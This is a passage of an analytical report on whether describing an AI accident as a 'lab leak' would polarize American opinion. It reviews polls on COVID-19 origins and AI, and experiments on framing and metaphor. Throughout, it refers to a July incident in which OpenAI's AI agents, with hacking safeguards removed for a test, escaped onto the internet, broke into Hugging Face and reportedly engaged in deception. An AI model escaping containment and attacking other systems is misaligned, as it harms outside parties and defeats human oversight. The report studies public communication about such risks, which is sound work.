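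The Politico–Harvard poll is an outlier in finding little difference between the parties. Its designer, Robert Blendon, was surprised by this and suggested that Biden's order had persuaded Democrats to take the idea seriously. But YouGov's poll that summer also came after the order, and it found a 34-point gap. The share of Republicans choosing the laboratory was also 18 points lower in the Politico–Harvard poll than in YouGov's, which Biden's order would not explain. The word "leak" may be part of the reason, since a Republican who thought China had released the virus on purpose might not have called it that.

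Despite the gap between the parties, many people are unsure. In March 2025, 46% of Republicans said a laboratory origin was definitely true, compared with 12% of Democrats. But only 26% of Democrats said it was definitely or probably false, and another 27% weren't sure. A speaker who mentions a laboratory leak to a room of Democrats will therefore probably find more people who agree than disagree.

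Other questions about the pandemic divide the parties at least as much. In the same poll, YouGov asked whether six policies from 2020 had been the right decision, and the gap between the parties on each was larger than the 32 points on the origin of the virus. It was 35 points on stimulus payments, 43 on requiring masks indoors and 44 on closing nonessential businesses. The difference between 32 and 35 is too small to mean much, but the virus's origin is probably less divisive than masks.

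Distrust of the official account is also fairly common in both parties. In May 2025, 60% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats had little or no trust in what the government said about the virus's origin. The share of Democrats had risen from 41% in March, and the White House put up its "Lab Leak" page between the two polls. The timing suggests that the page increased Democrats' distrust, although two polls can't prove it.

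All of these polls are American, and opinion elsewhere, including in Germany, may not divide along American party lines. Hart cites German press reports that Germany's foreign intelligence service concluded in 2020 that a laboratory was the likely source.

### Accident or intention

Many people who believe the virus came from a laboratory think somebody released it on purpose rather than that it leaked. When YouGov asked people in 2021 to choose between several detailed accounts, 24% thought somebody had created the virus in a laboratory and released it deliberately. Another 18% thought it was created in a laboratory and escaped by accident, and 12% thought it was a natural virus that escaped while scientists were examining it, so 30% in total chose an accident. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose deliberate release (39% to 12%).

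When YouGov later asked about deliberate release as a separate question, more people agreed. *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory*, a page on the advocacy site of America's New Majority Project, gives the overall figure for 2023. The group hoped such beliefs would build support for banning gain-of-function research. The increase since 2021 may be due more to the new question format than to changed opinions, because people could no longer choose an accident instead.

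More recent polls by Rasmussen Reports, an American company unrelated to Angela Rasmussen's satire, went further. *63% Suspect COVID-19 Cover-Up* (2026) reported on whether likely voters thought US officials had helped to conceal China's role, and *Toplines* (2026) gives the exact question. *Many Suspect COVID-19 Outbreak Was Not Accidental*, published on 1 July 2026, reported on a claim that the pandemic was a plan to reduce the world's population.

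| Date | Pollster | Claim | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–1 June 2021 | YouGov | Created in a laboratory and released on purpose | 24% | 12% | 39% | 27 |
| 4–7 March 2023 | YouGov | Released on purpose | 46% | 35% | About 67% | About 32 |
| 3–5 March 2025 | YouGov | "true or false that the virus responsible for COVID-19 was released on purpose" | 44% | 26% | 66% | 40 |
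| 10–12 May 2026 | Rasmussen Reports | How likely that some US officials "were involved in a cover-up of China's role" | 63% | 53% | 78% | 25 |
| 24–28 June 2026 | Rasmussen Reports | Likely part of "a secret plan by global elites to reduce worldwide population" | 45% | 34% | 59% | 25 |

The Rasmussen Reports figures need some caution, because the company leans right and its questions often do too. The May question assumes that China had a role to conceal. In *Questions* (2025), the company told voters that the CIA had concluded the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory and asked how confident they were that the CIA was correct, but did not mention that the CIA had low confidence in that conclusion. Its July article said that Gabbard's release had "confirmed" many people's suspicions, although her documents concerned Fauci and research funding, not a plan to kill people.

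The claim behind the July figure also doesn't mention a lab leak, so the figure doesn't measure support for one. Only 24% of people thought the secret plan very likely, and the rest of the 45% thought it only somewhat likely. That is still a lot of people. Suspicion that the pandemic was no accident is stronger among Republicans, but a third of Democrats also thought the plan at least somewhat likely.

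The main scientific dispute is between an animal origin and an accident, and US intelligence agencies agree that nobody created the virus as a bioweapon, according to Mahoning Matters. KIOS reports that Paul and the Trump administration say the virus leaked "either accidentally or intentionally", stretching the word "leak" to include a deliberate release.

Democrats may be as likely as Republicans to believe that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, which is the only version of the story that resembles an AI escape. In March 2025, 66% of Republicans thought that the release was deliberate, so at most 34% could have believed in an accidental laboratory leak. Among Democrats, 47% believed in a laboratory origin and 26% in deliberate release, so between 21% and 47% could have believed in an accidental leak. The true figures are unknown because YouGov did not publish how many people gave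 each combination of answers.

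## Does that division carry over to AI?

Calling an AI accident a lab leak could carry the partisan division over COVID-19 into arguments about AI, but the evidence suggests that the effect would be small. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to believe that the virus came from a laboratory, but they worry less about AI. The comparison might therefore lead them to take AI accidents more seriously, which would bring the parties closer together. This conclusion rests on opinion polls and on experiments that tested other words.

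### How a phrase could divide an audience

Listeners may infer a speaker's party from the phrase "lab leak" and judge the rest of the argument accordingly. The phrase is a fairly weak signal, at least if listeners go by what people believe about the virus. Morning Consult's *As Debate Over COVID-19 Origins Heats Up Again* reports a poll in which about two in three Republicans and 32% of Democrats thought the virus had leaked from a laboratory. If a listener meets equal numbers of each and knows only that a speaker believes this, the chance that the speaker is a Republican is 67 / (67 + 32), or 68%, compared with 50% for a random guess. With YouGov's figures from March 2025 (79% and 47%), it is 63%. People who bring up the subject in public may be more partisan than poll respondents, which would make the signal stronger, but someone who uses the phrase about OpenAI hasn't said what they believe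 about COVID-19.

The phrase could also reopen a quarrel about whether scientists and the government told the truth. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* argues that the scientific establishment damaged trust in itself by dismissing a laboratory leak too early. One of its examples is a February 2020 letter in *The Lancet*, organised by a funder and close collaborator of the Wuhan laboratory, that called the idea a conspiracy theory. A journalist writing for the Pulitzer Center disputes a documentary that blamed right-wing media for the division, and thinks the controversy is fundamentally about public distrust of science, not about left and right. If so, the comparison might cause divisions within each party as well as between them.

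This distrust could affect opinions on AI in opposite ways. People who think that scientists hid an accident in Wuhan will easily believe that an AI company would hide one too. But they also blame the government for funding dangerous virus research, so they may doubt that it should supervise the company.

A listener who associates lab leaks with Wuhan might think of China and forget the AI's developer. They could then take an argument for safer testing as an argument for building AI faster to beat China. This mistake is hard to make about the July attack, in which an American company's agents broke into another American company. The Chinese account 闻新洞察 used the comparison to mock the United States. The risk is greater when someone warns of a future AI lab leak without naming a company, because listeners have to imagine the laboratory for themselves.

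Another difficulty is that many people, including most Republicans in YouGov's March 2025 poll, think somebody released the COVID-19 virus on purpose. If "lab leak" reminds them of that, they may suspect that OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. They would then blame the company heavily for something it did not do, and would have little reason to ask for a stronger sandbox, because a sandbox can't stop a company that opens it deliberately.

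### What Borelli and Rasmussen can show

People on opposite sides of the COVID-19 dispute can use the comparison and reach much the same conclusion about AI. Joe Borelli blames Anthony Fauci for dangerous virus research, and Angela Rasmussen argues that the virus came from animals, but both used the comparison in texts that favour outside oversight of AI companies.

This is poor evidence of how audiences respond. Borelli and Rasmussen chose the comparison, and people who find it off-putting would not have used it. Both were also probably writing for readers who agreed with them about the pandemic. Borelli's column in the Washington Examiner mocks Fauci for refusing to answer questions in Congress. Rasmussen gave her satire the subtitle "And they say virologists can't be trusted to self-regulate", and her newsletter asks readers to pay for her advocacy for science and democracy. A better test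 would be to measure how Democrats respond to Borelli and Republicans to Rasmussen, which nobody has done.

Their views on AI may not have come from the comparison either. Borelli also cites a statement, signed by 1,370 employees of AI companies, warning that AI could develop faster than people can understand or control it. That statement alone might have persuaded him.

Borelli's column suggests how the comparison could win over Republicans. He admits that no Republican likes to take the lead on increasing regulation, then points out that Donald Trump was willing to intervene on gain-of-function research. Republicans who approved of that could see rules for AI companies as an extension of Trump's policy instead of a Democratic idea. But a reader who admires Fauci has to get through several insults before reaching the proposals. Both texts repeat the old quarrel even though they agree about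 AI, so a speaker with a mixed audience would do well to leave out Fauci and the virologists.

### Where the parties stand on AI

Four national polls in September and October 2026 asked Americans about AI without comparing it to a virus. They give a rough idea of opinion before anyone introduced the comparison.

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be a bad thing. The article does not break these figures down by party, but it notes that both Bernie Sanders, a progressive senator, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, had called for federal action.

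CBS News and YouGov questioned 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that opinions did not closely follow party. Overall, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The AP-NORC poll surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. They differed more on the pace of development and competing with China, which Republicans were more likely to think important.

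The most complete figures by party come from an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted from 9 to 13 October and reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table gives the poll's main results and two from AP-NORC. The gap is the Democratic figure minus the Republican one.

| Poll | View | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
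|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | High risk of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | A majority | A majority | Not given |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | High risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | High risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | The federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Two-thirds | 80% | 54% | 26 |
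| ABC/Post/Ipsos | High risk of more economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| AP-NORC | Highly important for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% | Most | Most | Not given |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

Majorities of both parties see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, the kind of harm that the July attack caused. The parties disagree about whether AI is good for society, with 51% of Republicans saying that it is. Majorities of both also want more regulation, but support is 26 points higher among Democrats, so agreement between majorities can hide a wide gap.

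The difference between the parties is much larger when a question mentions Trump. ABC's poll asked whether people approved of how he was handling AI, and 92% of Democrats disapproved. The Pulse of NH reports that 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved, as did 49% of other Republicans. The MAGA group makes up about six in ten Republicans, so about 68% of all Republicans approved, compared with at most 8% of Democrats, a gap of at least 60 points. AI itself therefore seems less divisive than the politicians associated with it, which is another reason for a speaker to keep Trump and Fauci out of the comparison.

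Many people may not yet have firm opinions about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. The ABC poll found 57% against AI and 42% in favour, with almost nobody undecided, most likely because it pushed people to choose. Voters haven't settled on a party to trust either, since 49% in the ABC poll trusted neither party to handle AI. A phrase may sway people without firm opinions more easily, in either direction, than those who already have strong views.

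### Which way the gap would move

The comparison could change opinion without polarizing it, because the parties start from opposite positions on the two subjects. 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think the government is doing too little to regulate AI. If talk of lab leaks lowered the Democratic share by five points and raised the Republican share by five, the figures would be 75% and 59%. The gap between the parties would shrink from 26 points to 16, even though some Democrats had turned against regulation.

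If Republicans instead thought mainly of China, they might decide that the United States can't risk slowing down, and their support might fall to 49%. If Democrats' support stayed at 80%, the gap would grow to 31 points, and the comparison would be polarizing.

Both examples use invented changes, and the polls can't show which is closer to the truth. They do suggest that a race with China is not most people's priority. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of other countries. But that question mentioned safety and offered it as an answer, so someone who hears only "lab leak" may not make the same choice.

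### What happened with "global warming"

In the best-known experiment on a politically loaded label, *"Global warming" or "climate change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 people whether they thought the phenomenon was real, using one name or the other. Among Republicans, 60.2% believed in "climate change" but only 44.0% in "global warming". Among Democrats, the figures were nearly the same, at 86.4% and 86.9%. The gap between the parties was 26.2 points for "climate change" and 42.9 points for "global warming".

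This effect is large, and it is the kind people worry about with "lab leak", where a label puts off one party and leaves the other unmoved. But the two versions of the question differed in more than the label. One mentioned the idea that the world's temperature had been "going up", and the other that it had been "changing". Some Republicans may have accepted that the temperature was changing but not that it was rising, in which case they were responding to the question's meaning rather than the politics of the name.

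Konrath suggested in ScienceBlog's *It's all in a name* that Democrats' belief may have had little room to rise, or that their opinions were firmer, which would explain why they did not react. The first explanation could matter for AI too. If 80% of Democrats already think the government is doing too little, more Republicans than Democrats are left to be persuaded by a phrase that makes AI sound more dangerous.

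Conservative organisations also seemed to prefer the name that made Republicans more doubtful. Schuldt and colleagues found that conservative think tanks favoured "global warming" on their websites, while liberal ones favoured "climate change". Trump did the same on Twitter, where 106 of his posts mentioned global warming and 36 climate change, according to SHINE's *You say 'climate change', I say 'global warming'*. A party can therefore use a phrase often and still make its voters less concerned, if it uses the phrase mainly to mock the idea. Republican politicians, by contrast, talk about the lab leak as real and serious. If their voters carry that attitude over to AI, they should become more concerned.

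Later studies disagree about how much the climate labels matter. A national survey by Cornell University, which Schwartz describes in *Climate Change Label Leads to Climate Science Acceptance*, again found more doubt about "global warming" than about "climate change", and Republicans accounted for the difference. Schuldt told SHINE that the gap between the parties shrank by about 30% when people read "climate change", compared with 39% in the original experiment. Soutter and Mottus tried to replicate the original result in *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*. Jesse Singal, discussing their replication for the British Psychological Society, concluded that word choice will rarely change people's beliefs on such a contentious issue.

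That is only partly reassuring for people who want to use "lab leak". Singal thinks wording may matter more on issues that have little to do with political loyalties. AI is probably still closer to that kind of issue than climate change is, judging by how many voters trust neither party to handle it. Wording could therefore affect opinion about AI now but matter less in a few years if the parties take firmer positions.

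### Experiments on the laboratory story

Two experiments in spring 2020 tested what happens when people read that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Neither mentioned AI, but they come closer than the climate studies to testing the lab-leak idea.

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2020), in *Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, recruited 1,071 Americans online. One group read that the virus had come from animals, a second that it had come from a Chinese laboratory, and a third that people disagreed about its origin. A control group read nothing. The laboratory article raised belief in a laboratory origin by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of that belief was associated with 0.63 points more support for penalizing China.

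Multiplying 0.40 by 0.63 gives 0.25, and the article had almost no effect on attitudes to China beyond this. Its readers were therefore about a quarter of a point keener to penalise China than people who had read nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. The strong link between belief and blame may exist mostly because people who already disliked China were more ready to believe the story. These results give only slight support to the worry that talk of lab leaks will turn an audience against China.

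The laboratory article also lowered people's ratings of how necessary masks, handwashing and distancing were by 0.26 points, and the article about the disagreement lowered them by 0.21. Bolsen and colleagues treat these drops as an effect of conspiracy theories, but the animal article also lowered the ratings, by 0.16 points. That drop was not statistically significant, but it is close enough to the other two to leave doubt about whether the laboratory story had a distinct effect. The laboratory article was also a poor model for talk of an AI accident, since it mentioned biological weapons and a possible deliberate leak. The experiment did not compare the reactions of Republicans and Democrats.

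In *Narratives and opinion polarization* (2024), Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues ran a better test of an accident story. On 7 and 8 May 2020, they gave 1,016 Americans extracts from Fox News and CNN articles about a laboratory accident in Wuhan, without naming either outlet. Another 1,017 read extracts about a natural origin, and 1,053 read nothing. Everyone then divided 100 points among possible causes of the pandemic. On average, people who read nothing gave a laboratory accident 21 points, and those who read the accident story gave it about 33.

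One of the statements was that scientific progress should continue rapidly "despite potential ethical and safety concerns". This is the closest that any question in either experiment comes to the argument about AI, although someone could reject the statement without wanting regulation. The accident story had no significant effect on the answers. It also had no effect, on average, on support for foreign trade or for preventing climate change.

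The average hid a difference between people in Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states. The table shows how much each story widened the gap between the two groups. A positive number means that people in Republican-leaning states became less favourable to the statement relative to those in Democratic-leaning states.

| Statement | After the accident story | After the natural-origin story |
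|---|---|---|
| Foreign trade is more of an opportunity than a threat | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Preventing climate change should have priority | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Scientific progress should continue rapidly | 0.14 | −0.01 |

The accident story's effects on trade and climate were statistically significant, while its effect on science was not. This is the best evidence that a lab-leak story can polarize opinion on a subject it doesn't mention. But 0.33 is only a third of one step on the scale. The natural-origin story also widened the climate gap, with borderline significance, so some of the widening may come simply from reading about the pandemic.

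The experiment also compared states, not parties. People in the sample from Republican-leaning states had much the same politics as people from Democratic-leaning ones, and the sample was younger, better educated and more liberal than the country. Antinyan and colleagues attribute the result to the social setting people live in. That may be right, but then the result can't show how Republicans and Democrats differ in their response to a lab-leak story.

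Neither experiment measured whether people wanted stricter rules for laboratories, which would be the most useful thing to know here. A London School of Economics blog post warned that even brief exposure to the laboratory story may reduce public support for policies to protect wildlife and the environment. If so, the response may be sensible, because someone who thinks a laboratory caused the pandemic has less reason to worry about the wildlife trade and more reason to worry about laboratories. By the same reasoning, a person who hears that an AI company had a lab leak might want stricter rules for AI companies.

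Antinyan and colleagues also offer some evidence that people can hear about an accident without inferring intent. They measured belief that the virus was a weapon separately, and the accident story left it almost unchanged, at about 8 points out of 100. But the story explicitly blamed human error, and the experiment took place in the first months of the pandemic. Suspicion of a deliberate release is now common, including outside the United States. *Outsciencing the scientists*, a survey of seven European countries, found that at least a third of people in each believed somebody had released the virus, by accident or on purpose. Those who believed in a deliberate release had 57% lower odds of trusting scientists than those who did not, although distrust may have led to the belief rather than the reverse. A speaker who means an accident should therefore say so and explain what failed, because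 "lab leak" alone no longer makes clear to every listener that nobody intended the harm.

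## Does the comparison change minds, and do others do better?

Comparing an AI accident to a lab leak would probably change readers' opinions by a few percentage points at most. A plain account of what the developer did is more accurate and may be just as persuasive. Nobody appears to have tested the lab-leak comparison itself, so both judgements rest on tests of other comparisons and other messages about AI.

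### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy used a virus as one of their metaphors. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what the city should do. Among those who read about a beast, 74% mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest mainly suggested social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% picked out the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

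Four more experiments, all online, tested when the effect appears.

| Experiment | What changed | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several phrases carried the metaphor | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | A single word carried it | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | People saw the word only in a separate vocabulary task | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | People chose which of four topics to investigate further | 40% | 22% |
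| 5 | As in 4, but the metaphor came in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

The metaphor made no difference when it came last, probably because people use a metaphor to interpret what they read after it. If the same is true of writing about AI, "lab leak" would have more effect in a headline than in a closing line.

Choosing between "rogue AI" and "lab leak" is a little like choosing between a beast and a virus. Before their main experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. People wanted to catch the beast and kill or cage it, but they wanted to know where the virus was coming from and how to stop it spreading. By analogy, a story about a rogue AI should make readers want a kill switch, and a story about a leak should make them ask about the laboratory. This difference worried Kate Klonick when she criticised the "rogue" story,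 but nobody has tested whether AI stories have these effects.

The experiments have a serious gap because they didn't compare the answers of people who read a metaphor with those of people who read a report without one. They show that two metaphors can lead people to different answers, but they can't show that either has more effect than plain words.

They also suggest that a metaphor may affect Democrats and Republicans differently. In experiments 2 and 4, 63% of answers from Democrats and independents matched the metaphor they had read, but only 49% of answers from Republicans did, about the share expected if the metaphor had no effect on them. If "lab leak" worked this way, it could widen the gap between the parties by raising support for AI rules among Democrats, who already support them more, and leaving Republicans where they were. The polls on COVID-19 and AI suggest instead that the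 gap might shrink. But these two experiments included only 85 Republicans, too few to settle whether the parties respond differently.

### A failure to repeat the result

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added the missing group, who read that "crime is a problem". The study was based on a later version of the experiment, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), in which the metaphor still affected people who chose from a list of policies. In the 2014 study, people ranked five policies, and each person's score was the number of enforcement policies in their top two, from 0 to 2.

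They ran four experiments, one with 253 Dutch people and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. In the largest, the average score was 1.10 for "problem", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.05 for "beast", the word that was supposed to make people want enforcement. Reading about crime seems to have mattered much more. In the two experiments that asked people for their views beforehand, average scores rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever version people read. Similarly, hearing that AI agents broke into a company may affect people far more than hearing it called a leak.

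Other researchers have had more success. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* found a difference between the beast and virus metaphors. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) found that Americans' views on crime had shifted since the first experiments, but the metaphors still influenced those views once the researchers updated their materials.

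### The average effect

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is the best guide to how much a metaphor usually adds. It combines 91 experiments, with 34,783 participants in total, that compared a political message containing a metaphor with one that had none. It includes Steen and colleagues' four experiments but leaves out the 2011 crime experiments, which had no version without a metaphor. On average, the metaphor moved people 0.11 standard deviations in the direction it implied.

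A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. To show scale, the table converts each effect into the percentage of people who would support a rule that 50% would favour after reading a plain text. This assumes that people's underlying attitudes follow a bell curve.

| Type of effect | Standard deviations | Support rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| All metaphors | 0.11 | 54.4% |
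| Metaphorical words | 0.04 | 51.6% |
| Metaphorical concepts | 0.22 | 58.7% |
| Effect on attitudes, such as policy preferences | 0.10 | 54.0% |
| Effect on beliefs, such as who is to blame | 0.29 | 61.4% |

These figures are compatible with Steen and colleagues' results. Their largest experiment was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, but would often have missed an effect half that size.

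"Metaphorical words" are expressions such as "under fire" in a report on the euro crisis. "Metaphorical concepts" organise a whole message, as when a journalist covers an election in terms of who is ahead, with or without racing terms. An article with "AI lab leak" in the headline that tells the story in ordinary terms uses only metaphorical words, so the comparison would probably have very little effect. An article that explained who kept the dangerous model, what the barrier was and how it failed would be closer to using a metaphorical concept. But it would also contain more information, which might be what persuades people.

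Brugman and colleagues counted blame as a belief, so the larger effect on beliefs suggests that "lab leak" could change whom readers blame more than it changes which rules they want. That would be encouraging for anyone who thinks the comparison makes the developer's responsibility plain. However, only 23 of the experiments measured beliefs, and the category also included factual beliefs and perceptions of threat.

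All these averages may be too high. Smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. The average was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter. But one check found only a single missing study, and adding it did not change the overall figure.

### Tests of messages about AI

Since 2025, researchers have tested several ways of describing AI and its dangers, but none of the tests described here appears to have used a lab leak.

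Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether people see AI differently when a text makes it sound human. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Across the 815 responses analysed, the human-like wording made little or no difference to most views, including how responsible people thought developers were for harm.

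This is a reason to doubt that "rogue AI" and "lab leak" would produce very different levels of blame. But the texts were neutral explanations of technology and did not describe an accident. The blame questions covered other situations, such as a chatbot that gives a restaurant customer the wrong opening hours. People also had to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility, so the answers couldn't show whether blame rose for two of them at once.

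A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing, but they held developers no more responsible than before. The safety testing result is weaker because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading. The articles also contained much more than a comparison with weapons, so the comparison may not have caused either change.

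A better-known comparison comes from a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Both surveys used the full statement, so they too don't show whether mentioning pandemics helped.

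Warnings of extinction seem to work poorly by themselves. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Warnings of existential risk did worst in every demographic group. One explanation they give is that people have experienced nothing like an AI takeover. The four researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand rules for AI, so they had a reason to look for the most effective message but no obvious reason to favour jobs over extinction.

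They published this eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, which gave campaigners a real event to talk about. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how a research firm tested a message about that attack. In dial tests, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. The first round, with conservatives and liberals on 28 and 29 July, used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For a second round in August, the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of the attack. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that many people were horrified. Most had not heard of the attack.

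These results fit Steen and colleagues' finding that the subject of a text can matter more than its metaphor. They are also the only results here about the event itself. But Engagious doesn't report the size of the effect or the number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an argument that AI makes people dumber. The account was not quite plain either, since its summary describes a model "escaping", hacking others and engaging in deception. The script also openly mentioned science fiction, so it is not surprising that people brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

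In the first round, people supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A more frightening story may therefore worry people more without adding much support for rules they already like. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, so speakers have reason to name the rule they want, whatever comparison they use.

### Other ways to describe the escape

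There are many alternatives to "lab leak". *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI, including an alien, an animal, a slave, a pollutant and a strategic asset like nuclear weapons. The review's summary table doesn't include a lab leak. Researchers have classified more AI metaphors since then, and according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), one of the most comprehensive classifications came out of conversations with language models. Experiments on how these metaphors affect audiences are much rarer.

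Maas argues that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. His example is calling AI a "product", which suggests that product safety law will be enough, but that approach misses risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. The July attack happened during a test, so "lab leak" describes it better than "product" would. But people also draw factual conclusions from analogies, and these can be wrong, as when "leak" makes readers think that nobody can shut the model down.

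Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, prefers to call the escapes industrial accidents. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) opens with the rule that people responding to a chemical spill should park uphill and upwind. He argues that governments regulate chemical plants because a toxic cloud can drift over people who never signed a contract with the plant. He contrasts Hugging Face with the victims of the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update disabled about 8.5 million computers whose owners had at least chosen the software. He says the victims of the AI escapes had no relationship at all with the companies responsible, which slightly overstates the contrast, since OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer.

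The industrial comparison fits the July attack better than a virus does because a chemical cloud doesn't reproduce and the plant can stop adding to it, much as OpenAI could stop its agents. It is no better at describing how the agents chose their target, since a cloud goes where the wind takes it. The industrial comparison also covers companies that merely use AI, which makes it more useful than "lab leak" for the many accidents that could happen outside a developer's laboratory. Mogull warns that any organisation running agents with passwords and network access is operating "its own small chemical plant".

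Like a lab leak, a nuclear accident endangers the neighbours, but its history is more frightening. Chernobyl is a close match in one detail, since its operators had disabled safety systems for a test when the reactor exploded in 1986. But the comparison greatly exaggerates the harm of the July incident, in which nobody was hurt. It could also make people think of nuclear weapons, which are built to do harm. The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends vivid stories and analogies that are easy to imagine, but says the television series *Chernobyl* may have taken this too far for nuclear power.

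In 2025 a commenter suggested comparing AI tests to test flights. The comparison fits well in one respect, because an aircraft maker, like an AI developer, tests something it means to sell. Air crashes also bring in government investigators, while OpenAI set the scope of the outside study of its own accident. But a test plane that crashes has usually failed to do what its pilot wanted, whereas OpenAI's system got out of its test environment and broke into another company. Of the four comparisons, this one is probably the least political and the least likely to make people think about containment.

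The plain account could be a single sentence: OpenAI removed safeguards from AI agents for a hacking test, kept testing after it learned that agents were getting onto the internet, and failed to stop them breaking into Hugging Face. It names the company that made the decisions and needs no later correction. But it requires knowing the facts, so it can't be written before an accident, when people who fear a catastrophe want a comparison most.

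In the table, the last column gives the evidence about each description's effect on people. The other columns are judgements.

| Description | Accuracy for the July attack | Who seems responsible | Political baggage | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leak | Good on the barrier; misleading on spread | The laboratory, if readers think about who ran it | High, because of COVID-19 | None on AI |
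| Industrial accident | Good on the neighbours and on stopping the harm | The company running the plant | Moderate; regulating industry is a party issue | None known |
| Nuclear accident | Good on safeguards removed for a test; exaggerates the harm | The operator, and perhaps the state | Moderate; people already disagree about nuclear power | None on accidents; articles that mentioned nuclear weapons did not raise developer blame |
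| Aircraft test | Good on testing a product; poor on containment | The manufacturer, or the pilot | Low | None known |
| Plain account | Best | OpenAI, by name | Low, apart from views of OpenAI | Focus groups responded to a similar account; naming who acted raised blame in other stories |

The best way to describe an accident that has already happened is to say plainly what happened, then add the industrial comparison if readers need one. The choice between "lab leak" and "industrial accident" is closer for a future accident, because a model whose weights had gotten out might copy itself, which a chemical can't do.

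### The experiment nobody has run

An experiment could settle much of this by giving people the same incident in four versions: a lab leak, an industrial accident, a rogue AI and a plain account. Each version should describe the same decisions by the same invented company, at about the same length, and say that nobody intended the harm. Only the headline, the opening and a few later phrases should differ. The comparison has to come early, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky found no detectable effect when they put theirs last. The facts have to stay the same because the two questions in the "global warming" experiment differed in meaning as well as in name.

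After reading, people would answer three sets of questions:

- How much do they blame the company and, on a separate scale, how much do they blame the AI model?
- Do they agree that AI requires regulation? *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a ready-made question with seven possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".
- Would they support a particular rule, yes or no? It should be a demanding one, such as government approval before any test with hacking safeguards removed, because a rule that 80% of people already support leaves little room for an increase.

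The researchers should record each person's party before showing them the story. They should ask about the origin of COVID-19 in a separate survey some weeks earlier, so that the question doesn't prompt people to think about lab leaks when they read the story. They could then check whether people who believe in a laboratory origin respond differently from those who don't, whichever party they support.

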